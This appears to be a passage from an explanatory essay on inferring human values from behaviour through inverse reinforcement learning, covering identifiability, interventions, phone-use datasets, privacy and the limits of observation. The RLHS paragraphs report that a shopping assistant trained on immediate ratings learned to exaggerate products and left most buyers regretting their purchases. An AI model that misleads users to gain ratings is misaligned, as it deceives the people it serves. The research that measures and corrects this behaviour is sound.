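| How often Clara chooses it | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| Value to Daniel | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| How often Daniel chooses it | 26% | 4% | 71% |

Working and taking the short cut bring the same result, so the result cancels out when the observer compares them. The log-odds of working rather than taking the short cut therefore measure how much each person likes the work, which is 2 for Clara and −1 for Daniel. The log-odds of taking the short cut rather than resting measure what the result is worth to each of them, which is 0 for Clara and 3 for Daniel. The observer can recover both values from windows of a single evening.

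The method assumes that Daniel values the result equally whether or not he works for it. Suppose he values the work itself at −1, an earned result at 3 and an unearned result at only 1. He will then work 67% of the time and take the short cut 24% of the time, and the observer would wrongly conclude that he values the work at 1 and the result at 1.

### The same values in two environments

Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. A single policy leaves one free number for every state, but a second environment can remove nearly all of this freedom. Suppose the agent has the same reward function in both environments, while the discount factor or the places its actions lead to are different. The observer can write the reward in terms of the behaviour in either environment. Setting the two expressions equal makes the reward disappear:

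log P₁(a | s) − log P₂(a | s) = [γ₁ × (expected V₁ of the next state) − V₁(s)] − [γ₂ × (expected V₂ of the next state) − V₂(s)]

The subscripts stand for the two environments. The left side comes from observed choices. The unknowns are the continuation values V₁ and V₂ for each state, and each action in each state gives one equation. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, the observer has 5,000 equations for 2,000 unknowns.

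The equations determine the reward function up to a constant if the environments differ enough, a condition Cao and colleagues call "value-distinguishing". Two environments meet it if every change to V₁ and V₂ that keeps all the equations true adds the same amount to the value of every state in at least one of the environments. If no reward function fits both sets of choices, the observer learns that an assumption was wrong. Perhaps the agent's values changed between the environments, or it doesn't follow softmax choice.

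Two environments can meet this definition and still be too similar to be useful. Suppose work brings Daniel 99% as much later benefit in the second environment as in the first. His log-odds of working then differ by only 0.03 between the two. Even with 95,000 observations in each environment, the estimated benefit would typically be off by about 1.4, when the true benefit is 3. If work brought half as much later benefit in the second environment as in the first, the same amount of data would reduce the error to about 0.02.

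People's circumstances often change without an experimenter, as when a university cancels exams, an employer closes or prices rise. Inferring people's values from how they respond requires assuming that those values stay the same. That assumption may not hold, because someone who has just lost a job may feel differently about an evening at home.

### Choosing what to change

An observer who can choose the environments can learn an agent's reward function much faster. Amin and Singh (2016) study this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for agents that always act optimally and whose rewards depend only on the state they reach. They set aside differences that no experiment could reveal, such as adding the same amount to every reward or measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars. They want to remove the ambiguity that arises when two otherwise different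 reward functions produce the same behaviour in one environment.

In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y, which lies on the way. The original path fits both explanations, but when the experimenter moves the walls, the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which shows that y also matters to it.

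If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter first runs a knockout tournament between pairs of states, in which the agent shows which state it prefers by staying where it is or moving to the other. One environment can hold hundreds of these comparisons, so with 1,000 states it takes about ten rounds to find the best state and another ten to find the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds each round, which halves the range of values the state could have. About seven of these rounds determine every state's value to within 1% of the distance between worst and best, for a total of about 27 environments.

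Real experimenters have less power, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only add and remove walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even in the best of many attempts, the inferred reward for at least one square was off by more than 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27. With 25 randomly generated mazes, it was at best 0.97, nearly as large as the smaller rewards.

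Cao and colleagues typically need only two environments because softmax choices also show how strongly an agent prefers an option. In these maze results, Amin and Singh also gave the observer the agent's choice in every square, which a short record of a person's behaviour would not include.

For people, the main difficulty is carrying out the intervention. A psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze, but finding out what a student wants in this way would mean controlling whether she passes. An online service can easily show different pages to different users, but it can't move their exams, so its experiments mostly reveal what people want from the service.

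### Following people for longer

A record that runs to the end of a plan shows what the person does when there is nothing left to gain. Because its steps are linked, it also helps distinguish actions that differ because of different values from actions that differ because they belong to different stages of the same plan. Collecting such a record requires observing the person's life but not intervening in it.

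For *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people's phone use for a month. They collected 1.9 million screenshots from 1,800 hours of use, which a model that handles images and text turned into descriptions of more than 360,000 actions. Although detailed, the data cover an average of only three hours per person per day. If all 20 people had been at random points in six-month plans, the month would have included the end of the plan for about three of them.

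A diary can add the purpose behind an action. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses two months of logs from 90 participants, supplied by a smartphone manufacturer. When the phone detected that participants had switched apps, they wrote a short statement of what they intended to do. The real part of the data set contains 13,149 intentions, or about 2.4 per person per day. These statements mostly help with small tasks, because Yan and colleagues define an intention as something a person can do in a single session, such as ordering a latte without ice. To study long plans, participants would also have to record what the tasks were for.

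Other institutions could supply data on outcomes. If a university linked its exam results to logs of students' reading, an observer could see which evenings of reading led to a pass. But linking requires knowing which student each log belongs to. The manufacturer anonymised the logs before sharing them, and Yan and colleagues did not receive even the participants' ages or genders. This protects participants but makes it hard to add their exam results later.

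First-person video from a wearable camera could show activities that screen records miss, such as a student working in the library or someone looking after a parent. It would also record everyone else in the room, including people who never agreed to take part. Even much narrower records expose other people. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that infers facts about people from what they do on a computer. In one test, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements inferred from their emails as violating their privacy, and one was surprised that the system had named friends.

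Privacy protections can bring back the gaps that a wider record is meant to fill. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) built Tempo, a system that infers people's long-term goals from a week of screenshots. Participants could pause it or exclude particular apps, and it automatically deleted images containing sensitive information such as card numbers and health record identifiers. These precautions are sensible, but they remove some kinds of activity more than others, so an observer could underestimate how much people's plans concern money or illness.

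### Asking before and after

Asking a student why she is reading may be the simplest way to find out. Before Tempo starts recording, users answer twelve questions on topics such as their roles, routines, sources of stress and priorities. Sapkota and colleagues tested the system on 14 people, with and without these answers. Participants rated about 80% of the inferred goals as accurate in both cases, but they rated 87% as reflecting their priorities when the system had the answers, compared with 73% when it did not. The answers mainly helped the system distinguish what mattered to people from what they happened to do.

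Asking people about their goals assumes that they know them and report them honestly. Some participants recognised goals in Tempo's output that they had never put into words, so a questionnaire alone would probably have missed them. Tempo could also rely too heavily on the answers, as when it wrongly told one participant that they were pivoting to a career as a software engineer. People can correct such mistakes, and Tempo uses the corrections to constrain later inferences. Making corrections takes some time, but much less than keeping a full diary.

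If the observer asks people for their judgements before an outcome is known, their answers depend partly on what they expect to happen, and those expectations can be wrong. This is a problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots to produce answers that people rate highly. For example, a shopping assistant can earn a high rating by exaggerating how good a product is if the customer rates it before using the product.

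Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, instead asked for the rating after the outcome. They trained shopping assistants with a larger language model playing the customer. In one version, the simulated customer gave feedback straight after the conversation. In the other, it first chose whether to buy and received simulated information about how the purchase turned out. The simulated outcome did not depend on the assistant's claims, so exaggerating would not make it look better.

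Liang and colleagues then tested the assistants on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about products whose features were hidden. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

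| When the simulated customer gave feedback | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings give no reason to prefer either assistant, although one of them left most buyers with regrets. Later judgements can therefore help an observer separate what people wanted from what they mistakenly expected. If someone watches one more video and is tired the next day, asking her about it that afternoon could reveal a downside that her clicks don't show.

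But Liang and colleagues gave participants their goals, and the outcome was a single clear fact available within minutes. The results of a long plan may take years and depend partly on luck. If 70% of students who study pass, and the 30% who fail all say that studying wasn't worth it, an observer who took their answers literally would count many sensible decisions as mistakes. Simulating outcomes avoids the wait but requires a simulator that can already predict where long plans lead.

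### Using what is already known about human plans

People often guess each other's goals from a few actions because they know what others usually want. An observer can do the same by starting with a prior over plans. Suppose 90% of people who read course notes every evening are preparing for an exam and the other 10% read for pleasure. Always guessing "exam" would be right 90% of the time, but it wouldn't distinguish one reader from another.

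To learn about an individual, the observer needs actions that are more likely under one goal than another. Suppose people with an exam open a past paper on 30% of evenings and people reading for pleasure on 2%. If the observer starts out 90% sure that a reader has an exam, ten evenings without a past paper lower that probability to 24%. The record has to be long enough to overcome the prior and include the actions that differ between goals. Sometimes no actions differ. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025), which infers users' aims from what they do on a screen, gives the example of someone who may have chosen a flight for its price or its departure time. If the cheapest flight also leaves at the best time, choosing it doesn't show which mattered.

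Language models make much richer priors possible, because their training data describe so many human plans. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the best model correctly predicted the category of a user's next intention, from about 120 categories, 54% of the time, up from 38% before they trained it on their data. These were small models, now well behind the best ones, so the figures don't show what is possible today. Comparing the model with a rule that always predicts a person's most frequent category would help show how much it had learned about each person.

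Systems that infer broader goals usually rely on participants to judge the results. In the email test of *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, 18 people judged 76% of the system's statements about them correct, compared with 74% for a simpler version that considered each email separately. Combining 200 emails therefore barely improved accuracy, although participants preferred the full system's statements and its confidence was better calibrated. According to the paper, it is easy to make accurate statements that are obvious and uninteresting.

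*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to infer motives instead. It records at least four days of computer use, looks for patterns and tensions within each day, and then looks for patterns across days. Nine participants rated statements from this system and the earlier one on a scale from −3 to 3. The new statements scored 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, compared with −0.37 for the old ones. They scored slightly lower for accuracy, 1.30 against 1.72, but the difference was not statistically significant.

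High ratings don't establish that a system has found a person's own goal rather than a common one. People often accept vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone as accurate descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Asking participants to rate goals inferred for someone else in a similar job would be a stronger test. Some results do look personal. For example, Tempo inferred that one participant found purpose in mentoring others and following development strategies in their home country, which astonished the participant. The ratings don't show how often Tempo makes inferences this specific.

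Prediction results give some indirect evidence that individual histories contain useful information beyond common habits. Shaikh and colleagues' method beat the best alternative by 39% when they trained a separate model on each person's history, and by 13% when they trained it on several people and tested it on new ones, though the two comparisons aren't identical. Even in the individual tests, only 17% of predictions matched what people did next reasonably well, and a model can predict actions without identifying the goal behind them.

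The length of the window matters, however good the prior is. One of Zhao and colleagues' participants used the system only during spring break, and she felt that several statements described who she was that week rather than who she was in general. Another had spent time cooking with friends, and the system inferred that this was in tension with his research and that the tension was bad for him. He accepted only the first inference. Watching him for longer might not have corrected the second, because it depended on which of his activities counted as a distraction from what he valued.

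### Why Bob's complete record would not be enough

No amount of observation can solve the version of this problem in Steinhardt and Evans's example of Bob, a smoker who would refuse a perfectly effective treatment for smoking. An observer who assumed softmax choice would conclude that he values smoking. But Bob may be in denial about the risks, or convinced that he would start again whatever he did. Both explanations can predict the same choices in every situation the observer could create.

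Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove a general version of this in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Perfect rationality is one planner, and hyperbolic discounting is part of another. Behaviour reveals only the policy the two produce together, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

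At least three explanations therefore fit everything Bob does. He may value whatever he does and always choose what he values most, hate whatever he does and always choose what he values least, or value nothing and act entirely out of habit.

More experiments wouldn't rule out the second explanation, absurd as it sounds. Suppose someone values work at 1 and its result at −3, and is more likely to choose an option the worse it is by those values. This person would choose exactly as Daniel does between work, rest and the short cut. Changing the environment would not distinguish this person from Daniel, because the reversed planner always cancels the reversed values. Cao's theorem and Amin and Singh's experiments avoid this problem only because they assume a planner from the start.

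Regret here means the value lost by not following the best policy. Whatever a machine does based on Bob's behaviour alone, some reward function that fits this behaviour gives it at least half of the maximum possible regret.

Preferring the simplest explanation of Bob's behaviour probably won't identify his true rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any program for a compatible pair must contain enough information to produce Bob's policy, and the three odd explanations need hardly anything more. A realistic account also needs information about which of his choices are mistakes, so its program will probably be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in that account adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't even establish whether the rewards have the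 right sign. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true account is the shortest.

We can still know something about what Bob values. People often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share assumptions about how values and mistakes work. A machine would need such assumptions too, and it couldn't derive them from behaviour alone. Asking Bob also requires assumptions. If he says "I wish I could stop", that is another action in his record, and it is evidence that he doesn't value smoking only if we assume that he is sincere and knows what he values.

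It may be more accurate to say that Bob values smoking and also wishes he didn't. Even then, a machine built to help him has to decide whether to offer him a cigarette, and his behaviour doesn't show which of the two attitudes should count.

Steinhardt and Evans discuss the idea that people's choices tend to fit their values better when they have thought carefully, consulted experts or tried the alternatives. If Bob spent a few months without cigarettes, talked to former smokers and then decided whether to smoke, his decision would be better evidence of his values than what he does when he craves nicotine. Christiano has proposed ways of building systems around such choices. Treating these choices as better evidence is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary, and it seems reasonable. It also turns part of the problem back into one of prediction, since an observer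 could try to predict what people would choose after reflection.

Reflection isn't a complete answer, because it can also go wrong. Bob might consult people who share his denial, or the months without cigarettes might change his values instead of revealing them. Careful decisions are also rare in behavioural records. At 20 cigarettes a day, Bob smokes about 100,000 in 14 years, and he may seriously consider stopping only once or twice. Ordinary Bayesian IRL would count each of those decisions once, the same as each cigarette. An observer could give the decisions more weight, but Bob's behaviour wouldn't show how much more.
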